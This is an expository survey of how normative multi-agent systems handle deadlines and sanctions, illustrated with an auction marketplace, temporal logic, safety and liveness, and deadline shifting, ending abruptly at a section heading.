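# Deadlines and Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems

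## Norms, agents and the systems they regulate

A normative multi-agent system is a collection of software agents together with rules that the agents ought to follow but can break. These rules, called norms, are obligations, prohibitions and permissions like those in laws and contracts. Researchers in logic, law and computer science developed the idea from the early 1990s on, largely for open systems, where programs from many owners interact and nobody controls them all. Much of their work concerns deadlines and sanctions, which are optional parts of a norm. A deadline is the time by which an agent must comply, and a sanction is the consequence of failing to comply.

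### Why designers regulate agents from outside

In this field, an agent is a program that chooses its own actions to pursue goals its designer or user gave it. In *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) cite Michael Wooldridge's account, in which an agent acts without direct human intervention, responds to its environment, takes the initiative and interacts with other agents. A multi-agent system consists of several agents in a shared environment, where each agent's actions affect the others.

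In an online auction marketplace, for example, buyers and sellers might send agents to trade for them. The operator who designed the marketplace wrote none of these programs and cannot inspect them. In *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, Dastani, Grossi and colleagues describe such agents as autonomous, because each pursues its own objectives, and heterogeneous, because outsiders may not know their internal states and operations. The operator sees only the agents' actions, such as bids, payments and deliveries.

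The operator nevertheless wants every sale in the marketplace to be completed eventually, with the price paid and the goods delivered, even though no single agent need have that goal. Boella and colleagues ask how a designer can make the whole system efficient while respecting its members' autonomy. They list three answers from Verhagen's earlier work: central control, which they think gravely jeopardises autonomy; control that the agents have internalised, such as social laws; and coordination through structure, which includes the learning of norms. An operator that cannot change the agents' code cannot install social laws in them, but it can publish a rule and attach a consequence to breaking it. Suppose it rules that the winner of an auction must pay within three days or pay a fine.

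In *Reasoning about Normative Update*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan give several reasons to keep norms separate from the environment, instead of writing them into the marketplace software as limits on what agents can do. Norms usually change more often than the actions an environment offers, so the operator may want to change three days to five without touching the code that transfers money. Separate norms are also easier to maintain and reuse. Agents can violate norms but not physical preconditions, such as having money in the account, and the right sanction may depend on the circumstances of the violation. Separation also lets a designer try different sets of norms on the same environment. They call adding a set of norms to an environment a normative update, and write that a key problem in designing these systems is determining whether an update will have the intended effect.

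### Obligations, prohibitions and permissions

A norm is a rule about what agents ought or ought not to do. Agents can break it unless the designer takes special measures. Boella and colleagues therefore describe norms as soft constraints. Some agents will not conform, and the system has to deal with them.

An obligation is a duty to bring something about or to keep something as it is. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2013), in *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines*, define an achievement obligation as a duty to achieve something that is not yet true, such as an auction winner's duty to pay. A maintenance obligation is a duty to preserve what already holds, such as a seller's duty to keep an item available while its auction runs. Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007), in *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, use this distinction as one parameter in a typology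 of deadlines.

A prohibition is a duty not to bring about a given state while the norm is in force. The operator might, for instance, forbid sellers to bid on their own goods. Prohibitions are closely related to maintenance obligations, since keeping an item available is the same as never letting it become unavailable. Both are violated as soon as the unwanted state occurs, for example when a seller withdraws the item. Achievement obligations differ because a winner who has not yet paid has not necessarily violated the obligation to pay.

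A permission makes an exception to an obligation or a prohibition. In the survey that opens Villata's special issue *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), Alechina, Logan and Dastani give the example of a general ban on using protected personal data, which a permission can lift in a particular case. Agents cannot violate permissions. A seller who is permitted to relist an unsold item but leaves it in the warehouse has done nothing wrong, so the question of what follows a violation arises only for obligations and prohibitions.

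The word "ought" is still ambiguous, and Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum, in *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, insist on separating what ought to be from what ought to be done. The difference matters when someone else does the work. Dignum, Broersen and colleagues, in *Meeting the Deadline*, imagine a person who has to write the introduction to a paper and whose co-author, tired of waiting, writes it instead. The duty is fulfilled if it requires only that an introduction exist, but not if it requires that person to write it. In the marketplace, the payment rule is about a state, because the operator cares whether the price has arrived, whoever sent it.

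The operator's published norm also differs from the duty of a particular winner. The norm is general and stays in place for months. When its condition comes true because an agent wins an auction, it creates a duty for that agent. Logicians call this detachment. If forty auctions close on a Monday, one norm creates forty duties, each with its own debtor and its own three-day deadline. In the framework of Alechina and colleagues, a detached duty lasts until the agent has obeyed or violated it, even if the condition that triggered it no longer holds, so a winner still owes the price after the auction page has disappeared.

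### States, runs and four temporal words

To reason about duties over time, researchers describe the marketplace as a transition system M = (S, R, V). S is a finite, non-empty set of states, each a possible configuration of the whole system at a moment. R is the set of transitions, the pairs (s, s′) such that the system can move from s to s′ in one step. V gives the basic statements that are true in each state. Every state has at least one transition leading out of it, so the system can always take another step.

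For one auction, five states are enough:

- s0: bidding is open
- s1: an agent has won and owes the price
- s2: the price has arrived
- s3: three days have passed and the price has not arrived
- s4: the sale is complete

A run is one complete history of the system, an infinite sequence of states that starts from the initial state and follows the transitions. The notation ρ[i] stands for the state at position i of the run ρ. If the winner pays in time, the run is s0, s1, s2, s4, s4 and so on. If it pays late, the run is s0, s1, s3, s2, s4, s4 and so on. If it never pays, the run goes s0, s1, s3 and then stays in s3 for ever. (Sellers in this small model always deliver.)

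The prompt payer and the late payer both pass through s2, so it is impossible to tell from s2 alone which of them broke the rule. Alechina and colleagues note that, in general, several paths may lead to the same state, and one can tell only from the path whether a violation has occurred. They therefore evaluate norms on runs rather than on single states.

Four words from temporal logic, the logic of statements whose truth changes over time, are enough to describe runs. The letters φ and ψ below stand for any statements about a state.

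| Word | True at position i of a run when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| next φ (X φ) | φ holds at position i + 1 | In the next state, bidding is over. |
| φ until ψ (φ U ψ) | ψ holds at i or some later position, and φ holds at every position from i up to that one | The item stays reserved until the price arrives. |
| eventually φ (F φ) | φ holds at i or at some later position | The winner eventually pays. |
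| always φ (G φ) | φ holds at i and at every later position | The winner's account is always open. |

"Until" is stronger here than in ordinary English, because the event that follows it must happen at some point. The example in the table is therefore false on the run where the winner never pays, even if the item stays reserved for ever. "Eventually" is very weak, since it is true whether the winner pays tomorrow or in thirty years.

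The operator can use these words to state its aim exactly as G(won → F complete), which means "always, if an agent has won, the sale is eventually complete". A system has a property when all its runs have it. The marketplace does not have this one, because the run that stays in s3 violates it.

### Regimentation and enforcement

A designer can deal with a run like that through regimentation, which makes the violation impossible, or through enforcement, which leaves it possible but detects and sanctions it.

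The marketplace could use both regimentation and enforcement. Suppose bidders must register first. The operator regiments this norm if the software discards every bid from an unregistered account before it takes effect. The payment rule is enforced instead, so the winner can fail to pay within the three days, but the platform then charges the fine. The part of the system, or the agents, that detect the missed deadline are called the monitor. Enforcement depends on the monitor because the platform cannot fine a violation it cannot observe.

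Dastani and colleagues illustrate the contrast between sanctions and regimentation with a short program for a simulated train station. An agent that stands on the platform without a ticket commits a violation, and the system fines it ten euros. But an agent cannot board the train without a ticket, because the language blocks any action that would lead to that state. They leave the platform open because checking every passenger at the entrance would cause queues. They also object to regimentation more generally, arguing that it drastically reduces the agents' autonomy, though designers disagree on this point.

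In the framework of Alechina and colleagues, a normative update removes every run (a possible history of the system) in which an agent violates a regimented norm. If the norm is instead enforced by an ordinary sanction, the run stays and the sanction is added to the state in which the violation occurs. The three-day rule therefore does not strictly guarantee the property the operator wants, because the run in which the winner never pays remains, with a fine added. The operator has to count on agents preferring some other run, which depends on the fine, their goals and how likely they are to get caught.

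### From deontic logic to programming languages

Deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission, goes back to Georg Henrik von Wright's work of 1951. Computer scientists took it up because, as Meyer and Roel Wieringa observed in 1993, their specifications mostly ruled out illegal behaviour and so could not state what should happen if it occurred anyway. Researchers soon added time to the logic. *Combining dynamic deontic logic and temporal logic for the specification of deadlines* (Dignum and Kuiper, 1997) treated an agent's agenda as a set of duties with times attached, and *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines* (Broersen, Dignum and colleagues, 2004) presented a logic devoted to deadlines.

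The field got its name and its own meetings in 2005, starting with a symposium in Hatfield, England. The organisers defined a normative multi-agent system partly by the agents' freedom to decide whether to follow the norms. A second meeting, at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in 2007, produced another definition, which lists mechanisms for creating, communicating, modifying and enforcing norms and for detecting violations. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2008), in *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems*, interpreted the new definition as a shift from a legalistic view of norms to an interactionist one. On the legalistic view, a designer imposes norms from above, and sanctions often supply the motive for obeying them. The auction with its three-day rule belongs to this tradition. On the interactionist view, norms emerge from the agents' interactions, and blame or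 exclusion frequently takes the place of formal sanctions. When participants voted on scenarios for future research, more than half chose social ones such as virtual communities, and fewer than a fifth chose classical electronic commerce.

Meanwhile, others were building languages in which designers could write and run norms. Dastani and colleagues at Utrecht found shortcomings in two earlier tools. ISLANDER/AMELI, a framework for electronic institutions, did not allow agents to violate norms. S-MOISE+, which organises agents into roles and groups, allowed violations but had no built-in response to them. The Utrecht group's own language included monitoring and sanctions, and *Programming Normative Artifacts with Declarative Obligations and Prohibitions* (Tinnemeier, Dastani and colleagues, 2009) extended this work to conditional norms with deadlines. By 2012 the field was large enough for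 some forty specialists to meet at Dagstuhl, where they drafted the seven chapters collected in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013).

Agents have changed since these definitions were written. In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) contrast traditional agents, which run on explicitly programmed beliefs, goals and plans, with agents built on large language models, whose knowledge they call a big black box. The definitions above still apply because they don't require inspecting an agent's internal workings. However, a fine may affect the two kinds of agent differently.

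### The claim about deadlines and sanctions

An obligation to achieve something guides an agent's behaviour only if it has a deadline, since without one the agent can put off compliance forever without violating the obligation. The deadline guides behaviour only if missing it has a consequence that matters to the agent.

Hindriks and van Riemsdijk trace the use of deadlines in norms to deontic logic, and add that an agent may lack the motivation to meet an obligation it can postpone indefinitely. The use of sanctions owes more to the designers of programming languages. Dastani and colleagues hold that a designer must state standards of behaviour and also organise the system so that agents follow them, by regimentation or by enforcement. Alechina, Dastani and Logan include both a deadline and a sanction in every norm.

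Support for the part about sanctions is less uniform. Dignum and colleagues leave the response to a missed deadline to be specified separately from the deadline. The typology of Governatori and colleagues allows deadlines with no sanction, and the interactionists expect many norms to survive without formal penalties. The argument for deadlines is stronger because it relies on little more than the definition of "eventually".

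## Why an obligation without a deadline cannot be violated

Suppose a marketplace rules that when a buyer pays for a product, the seller must hand out a receipt. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk use this example to show that an obligation to achieve something is too weak without a deadline. A seller who has issued no receipt after a year can still claim that she will do it later, and the rule gives nobody a ground for contradicting her. In full, the argument runs as follows:

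1. An agent has violated an achievement obligation only once the history so far settles that the agent did not comply in time.
2. If the obligation has no deadline, every finite history can continue in such a way that the agent complies.
3. Therefore no finite history settles that the agent has failed, and at no moment is the agent in violation.
4. A sanction can respond only to a violation that a finite history shows.
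5. Therefore nobody can ever sanction the agent for failing to comply.

A history settles a question if the answer is the same however the history continues. Broersen (2006), in *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL*, makes the same argument about a person who ought to stop smoking. If the duty is only to stop at some time in the future, the smoker can always claim that he will stop later. Broersen adds that most deontic logicians would not call a duty an obligation if nobody can violate it. On his account, a deadline makes the duty an obligation because it is a condition that gives rise to a violation if the agent has not acted before it.

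On any day when the operator must decide whether to fine the seller, the run so far is also the beginning of another run in which she complies. If she never issues the receipt, she does violate the rule on the infinite run as a whole, since "eventually" is false on it, but nobody observes a whole infinite run.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists have a name for requirements of this kind. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, while a safety property rules out something bad. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, defined both exactly for infinite sequences of states, which are the runs of the previous section:

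- P is a safety property if every run without P has a finite initial part that no continuation can turn into a run with P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite history has at least one continuation that turns it into a run with P.

When a program breaks a safety requirement, it does so at an identifiable point. For liveness requirements, "Defining Liveness" observes that "no partial execution is irremediable".

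The receipt rule is a liveness property. In the notation of the previous section, it is G(paid → F receipt), or "always, if the buyer has paid, the seller eventually issues a receipt". Any finite history, however many receipts are outstanding, can be extended to a run that satisfies the rule by adding states in which the seller issues them all and no one buys anything afterwards. Premise 2 applies the definition of liveness to a single norm.

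A deadline changes the classification. If the seller has one day to provide a receipt and the day ends without one, no later event can make the receipt on time. Henzinger (1992) observed in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that a requirement to respond eventually is a classic case of liveness, but a requirement to respond within a certain time has many characteristics of safety. He defined the two classes relative to a condition such as the progress of time.

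Hindriks and van Riemsdijk require that, for every time t, some state in a run occurs later than t. This excludes runs whose states occur half a day after the payment, then three quarters of a day, then seven eighths, and so on. Such a run has infinitely many states but never reaches the end of the day, so a seller who never issues a receipt also never misses the deadline. They then prove that if an agent never fulfils an obligation with a deadline, a violation eventually occurs, provided that no other norm cancels the obligation and nobody postpones the deadline for ever.

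Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Sarac (2023), in *Quantitative safety and liveness*, distinguish safety from liveness by whether one can falsify a property by observing a finite part of an infinite trace. A marketplace monitor only ever observes a finite part, so it can report that a winner did not pay within three days, but it cannot report that the winner will never pay.

### A logic of obligations with deadlines

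Deontic logicians tried to build the deadline into the obligation itself. Dignum and colleagues write Oₐ(p ≤ d) for "agent a is obliged to achieve p before d", where d is any statement that becomes true at some point, such as "three days have passed". They write Eₐp for "agent a sees to it that p", which takes one step, so p is true in the next state. Viol(a) is true in the states where a is in violation.

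Their simple definition is that Oₐ(p ≤ d) holds in a state s if the following is true of every run ρ from s and every position j:

> if d holds at ρ[j], and Eₐp holds at no position before j, then Viol(a) holds at ρ[j].

For the auction winner, p is "the price has arrived" and s is the state in which it has just won. The definition requires a violation in the state where the third day ends on the run where three days pass without payment, but none on the run where the winner pays promptly.

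This definition is elegant, but it creates obligations that no rule imposes. Suppose no rule requires bidding agents to thank sellers, but one agent's code makes it thank every seller within a day, whatever else happens. The day then never ends without thanks on any run, so the "if" part of the definition is never true and the whole condition holds trivially. The agent therefore counts as obliged to thank the seller. In general, any agent that is going to achieve p before d counts as obliged to achieve it.

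Dignum and colleagues suggest that the source of the trouble is a missing causal link. The simple definition requires a violation whenever the agent fails, but it does not require that violations occur only when the agent fails. They therefore propose a stricter definition, on which Oₐ(p ≤ d) holds in s if every run from s meets these conditions:

- d becomes true at some point, and there is no violation before that.
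- Either the agent sees to it that p before d first becomes true, and no violation can ever follow, or the agent does not, and it is in violation from that point on for ever.

Under the stricter definition, a platform that marked prompt payers as violators would not be imposing an obligation to pay. But this definition does not entirely remove the original defect. Suppose the bidding agent thanks every seller on every run, the day always ends, and no violation ever occurs. Both conditions are still met, so the agent is still obliged to say thank you. This matters less than it might seem, because norms are supposed to be rules that agents can break. Once the model includes a run on which the agent omits its thanks and nothing counts as a violation, both definitions correctly imply that there is no such obligation.

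The stricter definition has a more practical problem. Viol(a) indicates that agent a is in violation, but not which obligation it has violated. Suppose an agent wins one auction on Monday and another on Tuesday. It could pay for the first on time and then miss the deadline for the second, so a violation would follow the punctual payment. The definition excludes that possibility, so Monday's duty does not count as an obligation under it. Mellema and Dignum (2022), in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, make this criticism of an earlier logic of deadlines, which could not handle repeated duties such as paying rent because it allowed no violation once the agent had done what was required.

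Dignum and colleagues point out that the duty to pay the rent by the end of the month is a different obligation each month, and they consider giving each one its own identifier. But separate identifiers would hide the connection between conflicting norms, such as a duty to pay a conference fee and a later ban on paying for conferences. Mellema and Dignum instead label each violation with the norm, the agent and the time.

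### Deadlines that never come

The logic also gives a more precise way to ask what an obligation without a deadline is, by treating it as one whose deadline never arrives. Dignum and colleagues write this as Oₐ(p ≤ ⊥), where ⊥ is a statement that is never true, and set out three ways to interpret it.

| Interpretation | Formula | The seller who owes a receipt by a time that never comes |
|---|---|---|
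| Impossible | ¬Oₐ(p ≤ ⊥) | has no such obligation |
| Void | Oₐ(p ≤ ⊥) | has the obligation, but cannot violate it |
| Still binding | Oₐ(p ≤ ⊥) → AF p | must issue the receipt at some point, however late |

AF p in the last row means that p eventually becomes true on every run. The simple definition makes the obligation void, because a violation can occur only where d is true. The causal definition makes the obligation impossible, because it requires d to become true on every run.

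The "still binding" interpretation is closest to what people usually mean when they say that something must be done some day. But the formula AF p is stronger than a duty, because if it is true, the seller eventually gives the receipt on every run of the model and so cannot disobey. She could disobey if "eventually p" were instead the content of the obligation, as in the smoking example, but then no finite history could show that she had.

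A deadline is also not enough if the agent can prevent it from arriving. Broersen cites Dutch traffic law, which requires drivers to indicate before they turn off. A driver who never turns off never has to indicate. He calls such duties temporal order obligations, and he counts them as deadline obligations only if the agent cannot prevent the condition from occurring. If the marketplace required winners to pay before they next bid, a winner could keep its money by never bidding again.

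The operator can make the same mistake. Suppose each reminder resets the winner's deadline to three days away, and the platform sends a reminder every two days. The winner then always has at least a day left. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk note that continuous postponement in effect sets no deadline, and require every chain of postponements to be finite.

### When compliance becomes impossible

Premise 2 is too strong, because an agent can sometimes make its own compliance impossible. Broersen considers a borrower who has to return a library book some day and burns it, and a man who has to shake hands with President Bush some day and cuts off his own hands. Neither duty has a deadline, but in both cases a finite history shows that the agent will never comply. Something similar could happen in the marketplace if a seller destroyed a painting it had just sold.

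The definition of liveness does not help here because it requires only that some sequence of states would fulfil the obligation, even one in which the painting reappears from its ashes. A real system's runs, however, are limited to the sequences its transitions allow.

Broersen accepts these objections as valid but gives two replies. First, some achievements always remain possible. An agent cannot destroy its ability to stop smoking, for example, so at least some obligations need a deadline. Second, it would be contrived to interpret a duty to return a book as only a duty not to destroy it. He suggests that a designer could add a duty to keep compliance possible. The borrower who burns the book would violate that duty, but a borrower who leaves the book on a shelf for forty years would not.

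The premise therefore needs a qualification. Without a deadline, an agent has not violated an achievement obligation as long as it can still comply. The qualified premise is enough for the marketplace, where the usual problem is a winner who delays payment. An agent with no money today might have some next month, so its empty account does not prove that it has violated the obligation.

An obligation with a deadline can also be violated before the deadline passes, if meeting it becomes impossible. Dignum and colleagues remark that, if a model treats time as continuous and actions as taking time, one can establish a violation as soon as the agent can no longer finish before the deadline. If a bank transfer takes a day and the winner has an hour left to pay, the operator can establish the violation without waiting for the hour to end.

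Broersen raises another objection, that a designer might require an agent to divide its deliberation fairly among its goals, and the agent's design could violate this requirement even though the requirement has no deadline. The evidence comes from the program instead of the history of its execution. Alpern and Schneider note that programmers prove liveness by well-foundedness arguments, which typically identify a quantity that decreases as the program runs and cannot decrease for ever. Someone with access to a bidder's code might similarly prove that it contains no instruction to pay, and could exclude the bidder on the first day.

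Premise 4, that a sanction needs a violation in a finite history, is therefore false where the operator can analyse the agents' code and that code cannot change. Broersen replies that a fairness requirement does not concern the agent itself, which cannot choose a different design. A simpler reply for an open marketplace is that the operator has no access to the code.

### Agents and systems with finite lives

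Real agents and marketplaces eventually stop running. Alpern and Schneider treat a program that stops as one that repeats its final state infinitely often. If the marketplace closes permanently while a winner still owes the price, every later state is the same, so the winner never pays. The history up to the closure therefore shows that the winner failed to pay, even if the operator never set a deadline.

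The platform's closure acts as a deadline that nobody chose. It is a poor deadline because the winner probably does not know when it will come, and the platform can no longer impose the fine afterwards. If the winner's program stops before the closure, there may be no one to pay the fine.

Giving time a last moment does not by itself produce violations either. Governatori and colleagues assume that time is bounded, and in one of their examples the duty to pay an invoice lasts from its receipt to the final instant unless the customer pays. The violation comes from a separate rule, which applies if the customer still owes the money on the thirty-first day. Without that rule, the system would never derive a violation, even if the customer never paid.

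### "Within a reasonable time"

Contracts often omit a date, and the law then commonly requires performance within a reasonable time. This seems to be a counterexample, since nobody can name the day when a reasonable time for issuing a receipt ends.

But a vague deadline is still a deadline. Ten minutes is clearly not too long to wait for a receipt and ten years clearly is, so some finite histories are enough to establish a violation. In disputed cases a court decides. The United Nations convention on international sales also lets a buyer replace the vague limit with a definite one by fixing an additional period of reasonable length for the seller to perform. The legal practice supports premise 2 because the law supplies a time limit when the parties have not set one.

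Vagueness reduces predictability, both for the agent that has to plan and for the monitor that has to report. Software needs either a definite condition or someone to ask. Noumena Digital's commercial platform for programming contracts requires a definite condition. According to its documentation, *Time And Obligations*, every obligation must have a "before" clause with a future date and time.

### Charges that accrue from the first day

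A debt that grows every day is a harder case. Suppose the operator abolishes the three-day limit and instead adds one euro to the winner's bill each midnight until the winner pays. There is no last day for payment, but a winner that waits ten days owes ten euros more, so it has a reason to pay early. The added cost seems to guide the agent without any deadline.

The obvious reply is that each midnight is a deadline. The winner has one duty to pay by the first midnight or owe a euro, another to pay by the second or owe a further euro, and so on. This is like treating rent as a new obligation each month. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk's framework allows an alternative, because its norms can give the agent no time to comply. The winner could be late as soon as the auction closes and still have a duty to pay, with a sanction that grows with the delay.

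Both descriptions are consistent, and both preserve the argument if the charge is a penalty. But the operator might regard the euro as a price for credit and be content for winners to take a month to pay. In that case, a winner that pays on the tenth day has done nothing wrong. Each midnight determines how much the winner owes, but not whether it has met its duty to pay the price. If these midnights counted as deadlines for the original duty, so would any date on which a cost depends on what the agent has done so far.

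The argument shows only that an agent cannot violate an open-ended obligation by delaying, so nobody can sanction the delay as a violation. A price that rises with time can still influence when the agent acts. But even that price must be tied to definite dates, because a charge that fell due only if the winner never paid would never fall due.

### Why prohibitions are different

The ban on sellers bidding for their own goods, by contrast, can be violated even if it has no end date, because it is a safety property. Nothing that happens after such a bid can undo the violation, so the operator can impose a sanction at once.

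A deadline ends a prohibition, as it does any other maintenance obligation. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a bank whose customers must keep a positive balance for thirty days after opening an account, or have the account blocked. If the balance becomes negative on day 20, the violation occurs that day, ten days before the deadline. If the balance first becomes negative on day 40, there is no violation, because the obligation has expired.

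An end date also makes it possible to establish that an agent has complied with a prohibition. A finite history can show that a seller has broken a permanent ban on bidding for its own goods, but not that it has complied, since the seller could still break the ban later. For an open-ended duty to pay, by contrast, a finite history can show compliance but not violation. If the operator takes a deposit from sellers as security against bids on their own goods, it therefore needs an end date for the ban, such as the close of the auction, to know when to return the money.

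A single policy may need both norms with deadlines and norms without them. Mellema and Dignum describe a ban on littering in a plaza, which applies to an agent from the time it enters until it leaves. The ban has no deadline because dropping rubbish is itself the violation. That violation activates an obligation to pick the rubbish up within several time steps, and an agent that misses this deadline has to pay a fine.

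## How deadlines are set and what happens when they pass

A deadline can be a condition, as in "the seller should hand out the receipt before the buyer leaves the store", or a time, as in "the customer must pay within ten days of the invoice". Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, who use both examples, call the first kind a qualitative deadline and the second a real-time deadline.

### Conditions and clock times

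A condition works well as a deadline when the duty's purpose depends on some event. For example, a receipt is of little use to a buyer who has already gone home, so the buyer's departure is the natural deadline for providing it. Nobody has to know in advance when the event will happen, as in Governatori and colleagues' example, "I must finish work before dinner".

When a deadline depends on a condition, the agent has to guess how long it has. The other party may also be able to control when the deadline arrives. For example, if a seller must act before the buyer leaves, a buyer who wanted the seller fined could pay and leave immediately. Clock deadlines avoid both problems, because every agent can see how much time is left and no agent can make the deadline arrive sooner.

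Dignum and colleagues treat even "three days have passed" as a condition, which keeps the logic simple but means that it does not count the days. In the five-state model of the marketplace, for example, s3 is the state in which three days have passed without payment, but the model does not record how long the system spent in s1. They acknowledge that a deadline such as "within one week after delivery" needs a more powerful language that can refer to time explicitly.

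### Absolute and relative deadlines

An absolute deadline is a fixed date, such as 31 October, while a relative deadline is a length of time counted from some event. If the marketplace required everyone who won an auction in October to pay by the 31st, a winner on the 1st would have thirty days and a winner on the 30th would have one. The three-day rule sets a relative deadline, so it gives both winners the same amount of time.

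A single contract can contain several relative deadlines, each counted from a different event. Kharraz, Leucker and Schneider (2021), in *Timed Dyadic Deontic Logic*, describe an online shop whose customers must accept a home delivery between three and five days after ordering. If a customer misses the delivery, the postal worker leaves a notice, and the customer then has seven days to collect the goods from the post station. The customer may return the goods within thirty days of receiving them. In one example history, the notice arrives on day 5 and the customer collects the goods on day 18, six days late, because the seven days are counted from the notice and end on day 12.

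The first of these periods also has a start date, since a customer cannot accept the delivery on day 1. Dignum and colleagues mention a similar case, in which an employer should pay a salary between the 25th and the end of the month.

When a required action takes time, designers also have to specify whether it must only start or also finish before the deadline. In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017) count a deadline from the end of the action that triggers the norm. They allow two readings of the norm, which can cover either starting the regulated action within the period or both starting and finishing it. One of their norms forbids a rescue team to build a shelter within three time units of detecting earthquake shocks. Building a shelter takes four units, so on the second reading the ban would forbid nothing.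 In the marketplace, the payment must arrive by the deadline, so a winner whose bank takes a day to transfer the money has to send it by day 2.

The unit of time also needs to be defined carefully. In *On the Representation of Deadlines in a Rental Agreement*, Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007) translated a contract for a yacht berth into logical rules. The contract requires the renter to pay within ten weekdays of receiving the invoice, and the corresponding rule reports a violation eleven time units after the invoice. The rule matches the contract only if weekends do not count as time units. For an invoice that arrives on a Monday, ten weekdays take two full weeks, so counting weekends would make the rule report a violation too early.

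### A norm as a trigger, a state and a time

Hindriks and van Riemsdijk write a norm as a triple (c, φ, ttf). The trigger c is a condition on the current state, φ is the state the agent must achieve, and ttf, the "time to fulfil", is a non-negative number. If c holds at time t and φ does not hold yet, the norm creates a duty to achieve φ by the deadline d = t + ttf. The marketplace's rule is n = (won, paid, 3), with time in days, so an agent that wins on day 0 must pay by day 3.

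To follow the duty through a run, they attach a time to each state and two labels. One label lists the duties in force and the other lists the violations so far. Each entry is a pair (n, d), made up of the norm and the deadline. For a winner who pays on day 5, the labels are:

| Day | Has the winner paid? | Duties in force | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | (n, 3) | none |
| 2 | no | (n, 3) | none |
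| 3 | no | (n, 3) | none |
| 4 | no | (n, 3) | (n, 3) |
| 5 | yes | none | (n, 3) |

There is no violation on day 3 because the rule for violations requires a state later than the deadline, so a payment that day is still on time. The payment on day 5 ends the duty but does not remove the violation, which remains in every later state. Since the pair includes the deadline, the operator can work out that the winner paid two days late and set the fine accordingly. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk suggest a similar use for student assignments, where the teacher could deduct marks for each day of delay.

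The framework ends a duty whenever its content φ becomes true, whatever the deadline, so one action can end two similar duties. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk imagine someone who has two weeks to pay a fine of 50 euros and receives a second fine of 50 euros before the first is due. The different deadlines keep the two duties separate while both are outstanding, but if φ is only "has paid 50 euros", a single payment ends both. The marketplace should therefore identify the auction in φ, as in "has paid for lot 17", so that an agent that won two auctions can't settle both by paying for one.

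The time allowed to fulfil an obligation can be zero. In Hindriks and van Riemsdijk's example, a hotel employee must ensure, without any delay, that the entrance is unlocked when a client is there. Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, call duties that an agent must fulfil at once punctual obligations. Whether an agent can comply with them depends on the model. In Hindriks and van Riemsdijk's framework the employee can, because actions take no time and the clock advances only after they are over. In the logic of Dignum and colleagues, every action takes one step, so an agent whose deadline has already arrived violates the duty whatever it does.

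### When the trigger holds again

The table above assumes that winning an auction creates only one duty. But "won" is still true on day 1 and the price is unpaid, so the norm applies again and sets a deadline of day 4. On day 2 it sets another, for day 5. If each new deadline replaced the previous one, the winner would always have three days left to pay.

Hindriks and van Riemsdijk call this problem deadline shifting and illustrate it with two ways of emptying a building. In one, people must leave within ten minutes if an alarm rings, and the alarm keeps ringing. Intuitively, the deadline should stay at minute 10 even though the alarm is still ringing. In the other, someone announces over a loudspeaker that everybody must leave within ten minutes, then repeats the announcement two minutes later, which arguably moves the deadline to minute 12.

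The triple is the same in both cases, with only a different trigger, so the difference has to come from somewhere else. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk add two relations between norms:

- **Blocking:** if n blocks n′, then n′ creates no duty while a duty from n is in force.
- **Cancelling:** if n cancels n′, then an application of n removes any duty that n′ created earlier.

A norm can block or cancel itself. The alarm norm blocks itself, so its first application prevents all later ones. The loudspeaker norm cancels itself, so each announcement replaces the previous deadline. If a norm does both, blocking takes precedence. Designers have to choose between these options for each norm, because the right choice depends on the domain.

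The payment rule resembles the alarm, and the operator should make it block itself. Alternatively, the trigger could be the event of winning instead of the fact of having won. An event is true in only one state, so the problem would not arise.

Whether a reminder extends a deadline depends on whether the norm blocks or cancels itself. Suppose the operator changes the trigger to "the platform asks the winner to pay", which happens when the auction closes on day 0 and again in a reminder on day 2. If the norm blocks itself, the reminder creates no new duty and the winner must still pay by day 3. If the norm cancels itself, the reminder restarts the three-day period and replaces the pair (n, 3) with (n, 5), so a winner who pays on day 4 is on time. The e-mail could be the same in either case, so the operator should publish which relation applies.

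Under the cancelling rule, a reminder on day 4, after the original deadline, would give the winner until day 7. It would not erase the day 3 violation, because violations are permanent in this framework.

Deadlines can also become earlier. If the platform could send a final notice that replaced the original norm with one whose time to fulfil was one day, a notice on day 1 would move the deadline from day 3 to day 2. An agent that had planned to pay on day 3 would be in violation, even though its plan met the original deadline.

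### Endless renewal

If the platform sends a reminder every two days, as in the earlier example, a norm that cancels itself never produces a violation. Reminder k goes out on day 2k and sets the deadline to day 2k + 3, but the next reminder goes out a day before that deadline and moves it again.

Hindriks and van Riemsdijk exclude this by requiring every chain of postponements to be finite. They define a chain as a sequence of norms with the same content φ, in which each norm stays in force until the next one cancels it. A chain can consist of repeated applications of one norm, as with the reminders, or of different norms.

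The constraint is too weak in practice. A chain of ten thousand reminders is finite, so it satisfies the constraint even though the winner could delay payment for more than fifty years. A limit on the number of renewals would be more useful. If the platform can renew the duty at most k times, the last deadline comes no later than day 3(k + 1), because each renewal adds at most three days. With a limit of two renewals, every winner must pay by day 9. The operator could also set a final date that no reminder can move.

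Cancellation can also remove a duty without replacing it. In another example from Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, a lecturer's obligation to prepare a lecture in time cancels the obligation to finish a paper before its deadline. The lecturer then never violates the obligation to finish the paper, so their proof that unfulfilled duties eventually lead to violations excludes such cases. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk also forbid two different norms to block or cancel each other. They prove that their rules give each timed history at most one set of duties, so two monitors with identical records should identify the same duties for each agent.

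### Duties that lapse and duties that persist

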